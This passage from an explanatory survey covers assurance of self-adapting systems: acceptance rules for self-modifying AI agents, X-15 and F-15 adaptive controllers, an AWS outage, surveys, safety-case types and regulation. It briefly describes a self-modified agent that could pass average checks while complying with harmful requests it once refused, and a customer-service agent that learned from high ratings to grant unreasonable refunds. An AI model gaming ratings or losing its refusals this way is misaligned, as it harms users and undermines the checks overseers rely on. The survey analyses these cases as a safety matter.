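The lifetime budget reduced errors in a second set of simulations, where 0.15% to 0.20% of histories contained an error, compared with 3.35% to 3.95% when each change had its own 5% test. Almost all the errors it avoided involved accepting changes that had no effect. The stricter rule also rejected more of the useful changes, so final performance was lower.

Another experiment applied the method to an image classifier, but with only two proposed changes. The first raised accuracy by 11.9 percentage points on the test images, and the system accepted it. The second had gained 0.4 points on the images used to choose it but lost 0.02 on the test images, so the system kept the earlier version. This shows that the method can run on a real learning system, but two decisions are too few to confirm an error rate.

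*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) builds on the same method and includes a test for changes to the harness. Sengupta left this test out of the runs on 52 programming tasks because it took too long. In those runs, other parts of the system raised the number of tasks solved from 24 to 28 with one language model and from 29 to 34 with another. The paper leaves open whether the established guarantees still hold when an agent's own changes affect the data that it learns from and is judged on.

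Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses*, add a limit on how much a modification may disturb tasks that the agent already handles well. Let Z be the share of tasks the agent fails, and let δ be the largest average change in performance allowed on the rest. The modification is guaranteed to improve overall performance if its gain on the failed tasks, as a share of all tasks, is more than (1 − Z)δ. With Z = 0.2 and δ = 0.05, the gain must exceed 0.04, so the new version must solve more than a fifth of the tasks that the old one failed. The test also adds a margin for measurement error.

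This rule becomes harder to satisfy as the agent improves. If the agent fails only 4% of tasks, the required gain is 0.048, but solving every task would gain only 0.04. Cai and colleagues therefore propose a second rule that uses each candidate's measured losses instead of assuming the largest permitted change.

Both rules concern average performance, which can hide a loss of safety. With δ = 0.05, a new version may fail completely on up to 5% of the tasks that the old one handled well. If 1% of those tasks are harmful requests that the agent used to refuse, it could comply with all of them and still pass. To prevent this, the team would need a separate test on harmful requests, with its own limit. With a limit of 1 in 1,000, the zero-failure rule would again require 2,995 fresh requests, and the agent would have to pass the test again after its next change.

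## Evidence from flight, field use and surveys

The agents in these experiments worked on test tasks, where a mistake harmed nobody. Adaptive software has been used for much longer in aircraft, where its record includes a fatal crash in 1967.

### How the X-15's controller adapted

The X-15 was an American rocket plane that made 199 research flights between 1959 and 1968. A bomber released it at about 45,000 feet, and it could climb to more than 350,000 feet. Its control surfaces had almost no effect in such thin air, so small rockets turned the aircraft instead. The surfaces regained their effect quickly on the way down.

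A controller with fixed settings works poorly across such a range of conditions. The third X-15 therefore carried the MH-96, an adaptive controller that changed its own gain, meaning how far it moved a control surface to correct a given error. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the loop began a small, fast oscillation, a sign that it was close to instability, and then adjusted the gain to keep the oscillation small. In the online shop's indexing loop, the same rule would raise k until the database load began to swing slightly, and lower k if the swings grew. This wouldn't require knowing g, because the swings would show when kg was near its limit of 2.

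The system flew 65 times from December 1961. Outside the atmosphere and during re-entry, pilots preferred it to the fixed-gain controllers of the other two X-15s. In a simulator, it coped with changes that would have made the aircraft unflyable without it.

But the simulator result applied when the gain was near its critical value, which it usually wasn't in flight. Pilot commands, turbulence and electrical noise could push the gain too low. It could also drift too high, because slack in the mechanical linkage hid the oscillation that should have brought it down. Pilots rarely noticed when the gain was too low or too high.

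On two flights, however, the aircraft briefly became uncontrollable in roll. NASA traces these incidents to a chain of effects:

1. The pilot gave a command large enough to drive the controller's electronics to their limit.
2. The signal stayed at that limit, which hid the fast oscillation from the part that set the gain.
3. That part raised the gain beyond the critical value, and the loop became unstable.
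4. The oscillation grew until the control surfaces were moving as fast as they could, and then sustained itself.

The same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, so an oscillation in pitch could use up all their movement and leave none for roll.

### The last flight

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams took the third X-15 to about 261,000 feet. Barshi, Statler and Orr reconstruct the flight in *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*. One minute after release, the motor of an experimental probe on the wingtip began to arc and disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for almost three minutes. Nobody had tested the probe for high-altitude conditions, because management did not require such tests for equipment that was not critical to flight.

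The disturbance affected the flight instruments and the adaptive controller, the MH-96. The controller switched on the small rockets according to its own gain, which electrical noise could lower. This would explain why Barshi and colleagues describe Adams as working with rockets that cut in and out. They conclude that he had no reliable control during the disturbance.

The aircraft slowly turned away from its direction of travel. Adams's main attitude display had two modes, and he had switched it to the less common one for an experiment. He later seems to have read it as if it were in the normal mode. Ground controllers had seen erratic data and acknowledged his report of two warning lights, but kept telling him the flight looked good. Just under four minutes after release, he reported a spin.

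The aircraft came out of the spin into an inverted dive. Seven seconds later the MH-96 began the self-sustaining oscillation, with the control surfaces moving at their maximum rate of 26 degrees a second. The loads broke up the aircraft 17 seconds later.

Accounts differ on how much the controller was to blame. A photo caption from Edwards Air Force Base, *X-15 in flight*, quotes a NASA report that attributes the crash to "a stable, albeit non-robust adaptive controller". Barshi and colleagues agree that the oscillation destroyed the aircraft, but they conclude that the electrical disturbance started the accident and that Adams would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission early. They also think he could probably have prevented the oscillation by switching off the MH-96 when he changed to manual control, as the procedure required. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014),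 in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, likewise point to interactions between the aircraft's systems and to design flaws in the pilot's interface.

The accident board considered another explanation, that Adams was prone to vertigo. According to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*, the board recommended medical screening of future pilots and a heading display in the control room. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation affected him during the climb or the experiments.

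The fuller reconstruction is more convincing than the caption, but it doesn't rule out the adaptive controller as a cause. The MH-96 used the oscillation it measured to estimate how close the loop was to instability. Electrical noise could register as oscillation that wasn't there, and saturation could mask real oscillation when the loop was near instability. The gain could therefore be too high or too low even when the part that set it was working correctly.

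### The F-15 tests

Almost forty years later, NASA tested a neural network as the adaptive part of a flight controller. *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project* (Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, 2007) reports on flights with a heavily modified F-15 fighter. A conventional controller was designed to make the aircraft respond like a reference model with good handling. The network added corrections to the controller's commands and changed its own weights when the aircraft's response differed too much from the model's.

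The researchers simulated a failure by holding the left half of the horizontal tail still. A command to raise the nose then had half its usual effect and also rolled the aircraft. The network received no information about what had failed, only the errors.

The team restricted the adaptive part in several ways:

- Each weight had a fixed upper and lower limit.
- The network ignored errors inside a dead zone, which the team set at 120% of the errors seen in simulated manoeuvres without a failure.
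- The network ran on a separate research processor, while the flight-critical processor enforced limits and ran safety monitors.

Two pilots flew in formation with another aircraft and rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, where 1 is best and 10 is worst. Both gave a 2 for precise tracking with no failure and no adaptation.

| Position of the frozen surface | Pilot A, no adaptation | Pilot A, with adaptation | Pilot B, no adaptation | Pilot B, with adaptation |
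|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal trim | 5, then 3 on a later flight | 3 | 4 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 2 degrees from trim | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 7 in roll |
| 4 degrees from trim | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4 in pitch, 4 in roll |

Bosworth and Williams-Hayes found no consistent improvement. Pilot A noticed that the aircraft was more responsive in the second case, and the network reduced the unwanted roll by about 30%. But pilot B gave two ratings of 7, indicating a pilot-induced oscillation, in which a pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforce each other.

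The researchers traced the oscillation to one weight, which fed roll commands into the pitch control. This weight reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the response in roll. In their mathematical model, increasing another weight restored the normal response. The network never made that change in flight because the roll errors stayed inside the dead zone even while the aircraft was oscillating. The dead zone was meant to stop the network from reacting to trivial errors. A smaller one might have fixed the problem, but would have made the network more sensitive to small errors.

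The pilots were adapting too. Pilot A's rating without the network improved from 5 to 3 between flights, apparently because he had learned to move the stick diagonally to counter the roll. This left less for the network to improve and may have changed what it learned, because the pitch and roll errors it received now rose and fell together.

In a second series of flights, the team made the aircraft less stable by changing how its canards, small wings near the front, responded to the airflow. Bosworth reports in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft* that, without adaptation, the gain margin at the most severe setting was 0.6 decibels, meaning that a fall of about 7% in the control loop's gain would have made the loop unstable. At the mildest setting, it would have taken a fall of about 46%. Adaptation increased the margins, but when Bosworth wrote,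 the team had not yet flown the most severe setting with the network on.

The weights kept changing as the pilot manoeuvred, so a stability margin measured after one manoeuvre might not hold after the next. The network also had no direct measurement of this margin. It stopped adapting once the errors were small enough, however narrow the margin was.

Bosworth says in a summary of the tests that the adaptive system mostly behaved as predicted, and that turbulence and measurement noise did not harm its learning. The safety system disengaged it only after very aggressive pilot inputs. On the X-15, by contrast, an overloaded pilot had to remember to switch off the adaptive controller.

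### What a few flights can show

A few flights can reveal common problems. The oscillation appeared in two of the six formation tests with adaptation, and detailed recordings let the researchers find its cause. However, six tests are too few to rule out a rare failure. If all six had gone well, the zero-failure rule would still have allowed a failure rate of up to 39%, at 95% confidence.

The X-15's longer record has the same weakness. After 64 flights without a fatal accident, the risk per flight could still have been as high as 4.6%. After the crash, the record of one loss in 65 flights was compatible with a risk per flight anywhere from about 1 in 2,600 to 1 in 12. These figures assume that every flight was equally risky, although the flights differed in altitude, manoeuvres and equipment. To show that the risk was below 1 in 1,000, the programme would have needed 2,995 flights without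 a loss, which would have taken about 135 years at the three X-15s' combined pace.

The crash count also can't show that the adaptive controller made flying more dangerous. The third X-15 made 65 of the 199 flights, so even if all flights had been equally risky, there was about a one-in-three chance that the programme's only fatal accident would involve it. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the crash as the first and only loss of crew in an aerospace vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. That record is reassuring only if we know how many hours such vehicles have flown, and under what conditions.

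NASA's reliability models predicted that the MH-96 would average 200 hours between failures, compared with 100 for the fixed-gain system. Its 65 flights, at about 12 minutes each, total only 13 hours, which is too little to confirm that prediction. The prediction also covered only component failures, and the system could become unstable with every component working.

The two brief losses of roll control were more informative than any of these rates because they revealed the mechanism that later broke up the aircraft. Neither ended in a crash, so an operator who counts only accidents would have recorded both flights as successful.

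### An outage in a cloud service

Cloud services adapt far more often than research aircraft fly. Their operators seldom publish how many of those changes go wrong, but they sometimes explain large outages. In October 2025, a fault at Amazon Web Services, which rents out computing capacity, disrupted many websites and apps. Amazon attributed the outage to software that managed the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database service, in its Virginia region.

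The software worked much like a MAPE-K loop. A planner monitored the servers that distribute requests and regularly produced a new list of their addresses. Three independent copies of another program, the enactor, put the lists into effect. One enactor became unusually slow. It had checked that its list was newer than the one in use, but before it finished, a second enactor installed a much newer list. The slow enactor then overwrote that list with its older one. Meanwhile, the second enactor was deleting outdated lists, including the one that had just come into use.

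This left the database without an address, and the automation could not restore it. Engineers did so by hand after almost three hours, but the effects on other services lasted much longer. In one of those services, automatic health checks repeatedly removed working equipment and put it back, until engineers switched off the automatic response. Amazon also disabled the address automation worldwide until it could correct the fault.

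Belter and Głąbowski's proposal for mobile networks addresses the same weakness, an approval that is out of date by the time the system acts on it. Model checking might have found the fault before launch if the model allowed one enactor to be arbitrarily slow. A model with a realistic-looking limit on delays could have passed despite the fault. Testing would probably have missed it, because the failure required a rare coincidence of timing.

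The incident shows that a managing system can take down a service whose servers are all healthy, but not how often this happens. The same automation had presumably made many correct changes, and operators don't usually write reports about those.

### What researchers expect

Researchers disagree about whether adaptive systems can handle changes their designers did not foresee. For *Understanding Uncertainty in Self-adaptive Systems* (2020), Calinescu, Mirandola and colleagues asked 51 researchers in the field. They recruited 37 at three academic events in 2019 and a seminar in January 2020, and invited the other 14 personally. The seven questions, all optional, covered unanticipated change, uncertainty in models and the remaining challenges.

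The first question was whether self-adapting systems can deal only with anticipated changes. Fifteen respondents agreed and 36 (71%) disagreed. Calinescu and colleagues take this to mean that most of the field believes engineers can build systems that cope with some unanticipated changes. Some of the 36 attached conditions, such as limits on how large or frequent the changes could be. Others said that self-adapting systems ought to cope with unanticipated changes, though one of them added that the field had not fully reached this goal.

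The two sides may partly be using "unanticipated" differently. One sceptic argued that if a system requests help from other components with an unexpected problem, its engineers must have built it to do so. The F-15 network fits both uses of the word. It received no information that half the tail had frozen, but its designers had given it connections between pitch and roll that could compensate for a lopsided failure.

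Respondents also disagreed about when a system counts as aware of an unanticipated change. Five thought it was enough to detect unexpected symptoms, while six required the system to identify the cause. Detecting symptoms is sometimes enough for a guarantee. A monitor that detects an unexpected loss of braking can slow the car without identifying whether ice or worn brakes caused it. But the fallback still has to work in the new conditions, and whether it does may depend on the cause.

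The respondents' suggestions for handling such changes differ greatly in how far they can be guaranteed. Nine respondents would adapt existing actions, four would have the system create new ones, and three would use a default, fail-safe action. Engineers can verify a default action in advance, at least for stated conditions. They cannot verify an action that doesn't exist yet, and Calinescu and colleagues note that the four who favoured new actions gave no clear method for creating them.

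When asked about safety-critical systems such as self-driving cars, 44 of the 51 respondents chose assurance as an open challenge, 32 chose scalability, 29 chose integrating machine learning and 28 chose acting before problems occur. The question probably raised all these numbers by stating that handling uncertainty in such systems is difficult and offering a list of reasons to tick. Assurance's wide lead is still notable. In their comments, seven respondents urged caution or pointed to risks, such as a system having to act in a situation it has not encountered before.

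The 71% measures opinion in one research community. Even a random sample of this size would leave an uncertainty range of roughly 57% to 81%, and this sample was not random. People who attend conferences on self-adaptation have usually chosen to work on it, which may make them more optimistic. Within the field, the figure was 86% in the community around one of the conferences and 60% among the other respondents.

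### Belief, practice and incidents compared

In a later survey, *Self-Adaptation in Industry*, Weyns and colleagues asked practitioners who build and run such systems why they use self-adaptation, which problems it solves, and what difficulties and risks they face. They received 184 valid responses from 21 countries. Typical applications include automated server management and clouds that add or remove computing resources. Practitioners interested in the subject were probably more likely to respond, so the survey is a poor guide to how common self-adaptation is across industry.

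In applications like these, designers generally know the possible actions beforehand, even if they can't predict when the system will need them. Many of the researchers were thinking of more ambitious systems, such as those that learn or invent new responses. Experience with server management therefore gives only limited support to the view expressed by 71% of the researchers.

The incidents don't settle that disagreement either, because none of them required the system to invent a response. The MH-96 changed a gain, the F-15 network changed weights within fixed limits, and Amazon's software replaced one list of addresses with another. In each case the designers knew what kind of change the system would make. Noise, saturation, a dead zone or a delay caused the trouble by making the system act on wrong information about its own condition.

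These cases are also a biased sample. Investigators examined the X-15 closely because a pilot died, and the F-15 researchers chose which failures to simulate. Amazon had to explain an outage that millions of people had noticed. Adaptive systems that fail quietly, or whose operators fix the fault before customers notice, are largely missing from the public record.

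## How the range of permitted change shapes the safety case

Flight records, surveys, tests and proofs support different claims about a self-adaptive system, and somebody has to decide whether together they justify using it. Engineers set out that reasoning in an assurance case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system meets its requirements in a given setting. When the requirement is safety, they call it a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition in which a safety case is an argument that a system is "acceptably safe to deploy in a given context". A safety case therefore allows for some risk and applies only in that context.

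A system that changes itself may no longer be the system its safety case describes. The case therefore has to state which changes are permitted, and a wider range usually means more of the evidence must come after launch.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

Engineers often draw an assurance case as a tree, with the main claim at the top, supporting claims below it and evidence at the bottom. Calinescu and colleagues give a small example for the software of a heating system. The main claim, that the software is safe at all times, rests on the claims that the control function is safe, that the monitoring function is safe, and that the two are independent. Simulations support the claim about control, tests support the one about monitoring, and a formal proof supports independence. Without independence, a single fault could disable both the control function and the monitor that should catch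 its mistakes.

The online shop could make the same kind of argument to show that no order is charged twice. A proof covers the payment routine, tests with the card company check that the company acts once on each request, and a runtime monitor checks that orders keep their numbers. The argument needs all three claims, so strong evidence for one doesn't make up for weak evidence for another. If each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong could be as high as 15%.

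### Four types of adaptation

In *Safety-Critical Adaptation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, Simon Diemert and Jens Weber classify adaptations by their effect on safety and on the safety case. An adaptation is safe only if neither the new configuration nor the switch to it causes or contributes to a hazard. They classify each kind of change separately, so one system may have adaptations of several types.

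| Type | What the system may change | What the safety case must show |
|---|---|---|
| 0, non-interference | Only things that don't affect safety-critical functions | The changes cannot interfere with those functions |
| I, static assurance | Safety-critical functions, using options that designers listed before launch and showed to be safe in all permitted conditions | The system uses only those options, each is safe in all permitted conditions, and switching is safe |
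| II, constrained assurance | Safety-critical functions, using listed options that are safe only under extra conditions | The same points about listed options and switching, with evidence during operation that the extra conditions hold and that the system can cope if they stop holding |
| III, dynamic assurance | Safety-critical functions, using options that nobody listed before launch | The design is reasonably safe on the evidence available at launch, switching is safe, the system has a suitable way of judging new options and rejects those it judges unsafe, and it responds to warning signs |

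The safety case stays as it was at launch for types 0 and I, but for types II and III the system updates part of the case while it runs.

Diemert and Weber illustrate all four types with a water heater. Its controller sets the heating power from the current temperature error, the error accumulated over time, and how fast the error is changing. It multiplies each by its own gain, and the managing system adjusts these gains so that the water reaches a newly raised target within 60 seconds. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90 °C for more than two seconds.

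### The heater with fixed evidence

In the type 0 design, a separate safety monitor measures the temperature of the outgoing water. If the temperature exceeds 90 °C, the monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds. The managing system can then set any gains, as with the verified monitors and fallback controllers described earlier. The safety case needs evidence that the monitor works reliably and that no adaptation can affect it.

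The guarantee can still fail without any adaptation. Suppose the monitor takes 0.5 seconds to detect the heat and the valve takes 1.2 seconds to close. If limescale slows the valve to 1.8 seconds, the total rises from 1.7 to 2.3 seconds, which is too long. Designers can also easily make the mistake of assuming that one part of a system won't interfere with another. The X-15's wingtip probe was not critical to flight, but an electrical disturbance from it reached the adaptive controller.

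The type I heater has no such monitor. It chooses from ten sets of gains, and the designers have analysed and simulated each set under all permitted conditions. Diemert and Weber allow the list to be infinite, for example a continuous range of gains, if the designers can show that every value in it is safe. An example of such a guarantee is the earlier result that the shop's indexing loop does not diverge for any k between 0 and 0.4.

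The designers must also show that switching is safe, which ten separate simulations don't establish. If the controller has stored an accumulated error of 100 and a switch raises the gain on it from 0.2 to 0.5, that part of the heating command jumps from 20% to 50% of full power. The managing system could avoid the jump by rescaling the stored value to 40, but the safety case would have to include evidence that it always does so.

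Diemert and Weber point out that a type I system can use machine learning to choose among the listed options, and they argue that a poor choice would affect only performance. This is true if the evidence about switching covers every sequence of options the algorithm might choose. Otherwise, an algorithm that switches rapidly could cause a hazard even though each option is safe by itself.

Type I also limits performance. Every set of gains must be safe in both warm, slow-moving water and cold, fast-moving water, so the designers may have to choose cautious gains. A heater in a cold region might then miss the 60-second target even though faster heating would be safe there.

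### The heater with evidence from operation

A type II heater can use the faster settings. It starts with option 1, a conservative set of gains that is safe for a wide range of conditions. In a northern town, it measures the incoming water for a long time and finds with high confidence that the flow is fast and the temperature consistently below 2 °C. It then switches to option 9, which has large gains and is safe only under those conditions. It also adds the new conditions and the measurements that support them to the safety case.

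The danger is that conditions change afterwards. If the flow halves, each kilowatt heats the water by twice as many degrees. This has the same effect as the rise in g in the shop's indexing loop, so gains that worked well before may now make the temperature overshoot. Even a large number of measurements from January is poor evidence about the flow in July.

Diemert and Weber therefore require an argument about what happens when the conditions stop holding. In the text, they require violations to be either safely handled or acceptably unlikely, but in their summary table the second option is that violations are impossible. Impossibility is much harder to show for a town's water supply.

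They also require each type II adaptation to tighten the restrictions on where the system may operate. Taken literally, this rules out returning to option 1 when the water warms up, because option 1 has looser restrictions, even though returning would often be the safest response. Designers could treat the return as part of handling a violation, but the classification would be clearer if it explicitly allowed the return.

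In the type III heater, a neural network sets the heating power, and the managing system can change the network's weights and structure. There are too many possible networks to check before launch, so the managing system runs each candidate through a set of simulations and installs it if it passes. It adds the results to the safety case and restarts its count of warning signs.

One warning sign is the time the outgoing water spends within 5% of the 90 °C limit. If this exceeds 60 seconds in an hour, the heater takes a fail-safe action and resets the controller. But restarting the count after each change weakens this check. A heater that installs a new network every half hour could spend 50 seconds near the limit under each one, or 100 seconds an hour, without triggering the fail-safe action. Designers could keep a second count that continues across changes.

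The simulations have the same limits as any other test, especially if the managing system reuses the same scenarios to choose between candidates. Diemert and Weber accept that some uncertainty will remain, and follow an approach in which developers do rigorous but imperfect work before launch and then monitor the system closely.

They have tried the classification only on this heater, and say they would probably recommend the simple safety monitor for a real one. The other types matter where no independent monitor is feasible. They suggest regulators could use the types alongside existing risk levels, so that a type III change to a dangerous machine would face closer scrutiny than a type I change to the same one.

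### How ENTRUST completes a case during operation

ENTRUST, the method that Calinescu and colleagues developed, automates part of this work. Engineers write most of the argument before launch and leave gaps for evidence that will be available only later. The method has seven stages:

1. Engineers model the managing system, the managed system and its surroundings, leaving unknown quantities such as failure rates open.
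2. They use model checking to verify the managing system's logic, for example that it never deadlocks and carries out every plan.
3. They put this evidence into a standard argument and mark the gaps.
4. They assemble the managing system, which runs the verified models directly.
5. They launch the system, preferably in a fail-safe configuration.
6. When conditions change, the managing system updates its models, checks the available configurations by runtime quantitative verification, and selects one.
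7. It fills the gaps in the argument with the new results and stores that version of the case.

Calinescu and colleagues tried the method on two systems:

| | Underwater vehicle | Currency trading |
|---|---|---|
| Main requirements | At least 20 accurate measurements and at most 120 joules per 10 metres | At least a 90% chance of completing each run, and at most 5 seconds of total response time |
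| What can change | Speed, and which of three sensors are on | Which of two providers performs each of six services |
| Configurations | 147 | 64 |
| Fail-safe if none is found within 2 seconds | Stop moving | Place no order |
| Time to check the configurations | Under 1.5 seconds | Under 2 seconds |

Before launch, the vehicle's safety case contains evidence that the managing system will set the speed to zero if it cannot find a suitable configuration in time. The case does not yet contain evidence about accuracy or energy use, because these depend on how the sensors perform during the mission.

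The vehicle starts with sensors 2 and 3 on and travels at 2.8 metres a second. Sensor 3 then slows from four measurements a second to one, so keeping this configuration would produce only 13 accurate measurements per 10 metres. The managing system checks all 147 configurations, replaces sensor 3 with sensor 1 and raises the speed to 3.2 metres a second. It then adds the results for the new configuration to the safety case. When sensors 2 and 3 both later deteriorate, it uses sensor 1 alone and slows the vehicle to 2.1 metres a second.

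In the trading system, the reliability of one service fell from 97.6% to 90%, so the managing system switched to a more expensive provider with 99.5% reliability. This left enough margin to choose a faster but slightly less reliable provider for another service.

Checking the managing system's logic before launch typically took several minutes per property, and always less than 12. The checks during operation were much faster, but their time grew exponentially with the size of the system. Calinescu and colleagues consider their implementation suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. In the slowest cases, the trading system already used most of its two-second allowance, so adding a few more providers could cause it to unnecessarily stop trading after a change.

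The experiments support the claim that ENTRUST can choose suitable configurations and document the choice. They are weaker evidence that the resulting cases would satisfy a regulator, because the researchers simulated the changes and judged the cases themselves. ENTRUST also assumes that the requirements and the managed system are correct.

It does not fit neatly into Diemert and Weber's classification either. The designers list all 147 configurations before launch, as in types I and II, but the vehicle determines only during operation which ones meet the main requirements, as in type III. Diemert and Weber acknowledge that they may have missed some types. Their classification would probably be better if it separated when the options are listed from when they are checked.

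### Sharing the work between people and the system

ENTRUST fills the gaps automatically, but engineers may also need to revise the argument itself. Weyns, Bencomo and colleagues (2019) propose in *Perpetual Assurances for Self-Adaptive Systems* that people and the system keep producing evidence together throughout the system's life. They list 15 sources of uncertainty that make this necessary. One is model drift, in which the system changes but the model of it stays the same. Another is multiple ownership, in which a component's owner may change it without telling anyone.

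Engineers can do the slow work in advance and leave the system to finish it. In the shop's delivery-price example, they could derive the formula (1 − p)² once, and the running system would only have to insert its latest estimate of p. They could also verify a range of safe behaviour before launch and have the system check whether each change stays inside it.

Weyns and colleagues set ten requirements for such a process. The system must observe and measure its uncertainties, including overlapping ones, and it must produce new evidence and add it to the argument. People may have to contribute some of the evidence, and they must be able to audit all of it. The process must not disturb the service, and it must update the case before the system does anything the existing version doesn't cover.

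Some of these requirements conflict. If an expert needs two days to review a change, the system must stay in its old configuration or a fail-safe one for those two days. That delay may be acceptable for a new trading strategy but not for an underwater vehicle with a failing sensor. Calinescu and colleagues suggest that people could approve only major reconfigurations, which requires a reliable way to identify which ones are major.

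Weyns and colleagues also require evidence for the tools and human activities that produce the evidence. For example, a model checker that runs inside the system would need certification for that use. ENTRUST relies on tests of its virtual machine and on the long record of its two model checkers. This is reasonable support, but a safety case that describes the results as formally verified should also mention that the software producing them has not been formally verified.

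*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep the safety case current through later software updates as well. Each claim would have links to the evidence and monitors it depends on, and an estimate of the work needed to replace that evidence. If a monitor detected a broken assumption, or confidence in a claim fell below a threshold such as 0.95, the system would reopen the claim. After an update, engineers would sort claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then choose a proof, a simulation or a manual review for those that needed new evidence.

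So far, they have built only the part for use before launch. Their program runs a model checker whenever an engineer saves a change to the list of properties, then regenerates the argument with the new results. They demonstrate it on a model of a robot that inspects a nuclear store. The robot slows down when radiation reaches a warning level and stops at a critical level. Engineers still have to add the links to monitors and the results from a second verification tool by hand. Updating the case during operation and after later changes remains future work.

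### Failure estimates for each situation

A case that relies on operating data also needs a way to update its failure rates. In *CUBICS*, Herd, Kelly and Trapp (2026) do this separately for each situation, such as rain at night. They estimate the success rate as the number of successes plus one, divided by the number of trials plus two. With no data, the estimate is 50%, and they label it completely uncertain. The uncertainty shrinks as trials accumulate.

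If the system isn't sure which situation it is in, it divides each result between the possible situations. For example, if it is 80% sure that it is raining and a detection fails, it adds 0.8 of a failure to the record for rain and 0.2 to the record for dry weather. The method then weights the estimate for each situation by how often that situation occurs to get an overall figure.

Herd and colleagues applied this to a neural network that detects people in images from cars:

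| Situation | People in the images | Estimated share detected |
|---|---|---|
| All situations together | 24,650 | 65.3% |
| Clear weather, daytime | 4,242 | 65.0% |
| Rain, night | 375 | 58.1% |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 22 | 25.0% |

The overall figure barely reflects the poor result in fog, because fog is so rare in the data. A safety case that used only the 65.3% would give no reason to restrict the car in fog. Herd and colleagues recommend either such a restriction or more testing, and describe fog at dawn or dusk as a situation where performance looks adequate but there are too few data. Their data support a stronger conclusion. The network detected five of the 22 people, and if those were independent cases, the true rate is probably between about 8% and 45%, which is enough to conclude that it performs worse there than in clear daylight.

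The method never discounts old results, which is a serious weakness for systems that change. Suppose a component succeeded in 9,900 of 10,000 trials, and an adaptation then lowers its success rate to 50%. After 100 more trials with 50 failures, the estimate has fallen only from 99.0% to 98.5%. The managing system could start a new count after each adaptation, but it would then begin with no data about the new version. Herd and colleagues plan to add discounting, which would gradually reduce the influence of old results.

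The list of situations also limits the method. If nobody has included wildfire smoke, the system will record results from smoky conditions under fog or clear weather, where they may go unnoticed among many others. But a longer list leaves less data for each situation. Ten yes-or-no conditions produce 1,024 situations, which would leave an average of 24 people per situation in this dataset.

### Updated evidence and flawed arguments

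An automatically updated safety case may keep adding new evidence to an argument that was wrong from the start. ENTRUST fills gaps in a fixed argument, so if the argument omits a requirement, the system will never collect evidence about it. In the earlier delivery-price example, the model wrongly treated the two attempts as independent. Each update to a case built on that model would give a newer and apparently more precise failure rate, but it would still be about a tenth of the true rate.

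The inspection robot is a real example. One of its listed properties is that warning-level radiation always puts the robot into caution mode. But the formula Abeywickrama and colleagues give the model checker requires only that warning-level radiation and caution mode occur together at least once. A robot that responded correctly once and ignored every later warning would satisfy it. Each time the program regenerated the argument, it would attach a new result to the wrong formula. The mistake does not necessarily make the robot unsafe, because a check in the second tool covers the speed command after every radiation reading.

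Monitoring can miss such a flaw if it depends on the same assumption. Suppose limescale makes the water heater's temperature sensor read six degrees too low. When the water is at 91 °C, the sensor reads 85 °C, just below the warning range. The type III heater could then exceed the limit for hours while its monitoring added these readings to the safety case as evidence of safe operation.

A fixed safety case can contain the same errors, and it may go unchecked for years. Updating the case at least creates opportunities to compare its predictions with results. If the shop's requests fail far more often than its model predicts, the system should reopen the claim that the attempts are independent, because recalculating p alone would leave the flaw in place. This is the main advantage of the reopening mechanism Abeywickrama and colleagues propose, although they have not yet tested it in operation.

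Human audits help too, but auditors cannot read everything, since a system that adapts every ten minutes produces 144 versions of its safety case a day. Auditors could examine the fixed part of the argument closely, check a random sample of the updates, and investigate every disagreement between predictions and results. The objection is therefore a good reason not to assume that an up-to-date case is correct, but it isn't a good reason to stop updating the case.

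### What authorities accept

Regulators have mostly dealt with changes after approval by asking developers to specify them beforehand. In the United States, the maker of a medical device normally needs new authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, federal law has allowed the FDA to authorise some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

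Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, a plan for AI software describes the intended modifications, explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. The software can install the modifications automatically if the plan provides for it. Suppose a plan allows a manufacturer to retrain a pneumonia detector for new scanners, provided it still finds at least 90% of cases in a separate test set. If a retrained version finds only 88%, the manufacturer may not introduce it under the plan. A version that also diagnoses lung cancer would fall outside the plan, however well it performed.

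The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that a system meets the Act's requirements. For a system that keeps learning after release, changes do not count as substantial if the provider specified them at the first assessment and included them in the technical documentation. The Act also requires providers to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence the data it later learns from. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent, which learned from high ratings to grant unreasonable refunds, had a similar loop.

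The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's March 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train and freeze before approval, but not models that keep learning in operation. An applicant therefore could not use it to justify a neural network like the one in NASA's F-15, which changed its weights in flight.

An authority may permit a wider range of changes when a human supervises the system. Calinescu and colleagues reported in 2017 that British rules allowed self-adaptation in some functions of unmanned aircraft weighing up to 20 kg, as long as the aircraft stayed within sight of a human operator.

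The FDA's approach comes closest to type III, because it can accept a version that did not exist at approval if that version passes a procedure approved in advance. But the plan must still describe the kinds of modification, so the range of permitted change is much narrower than if an agent could rewrite any part of its code. The AI Act's exception also covers only changes that the provider fixed in advance. It would be hard to apply to an agent whose developers could say how it accepts changes but not what the changes will be.

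### Safety cases for training

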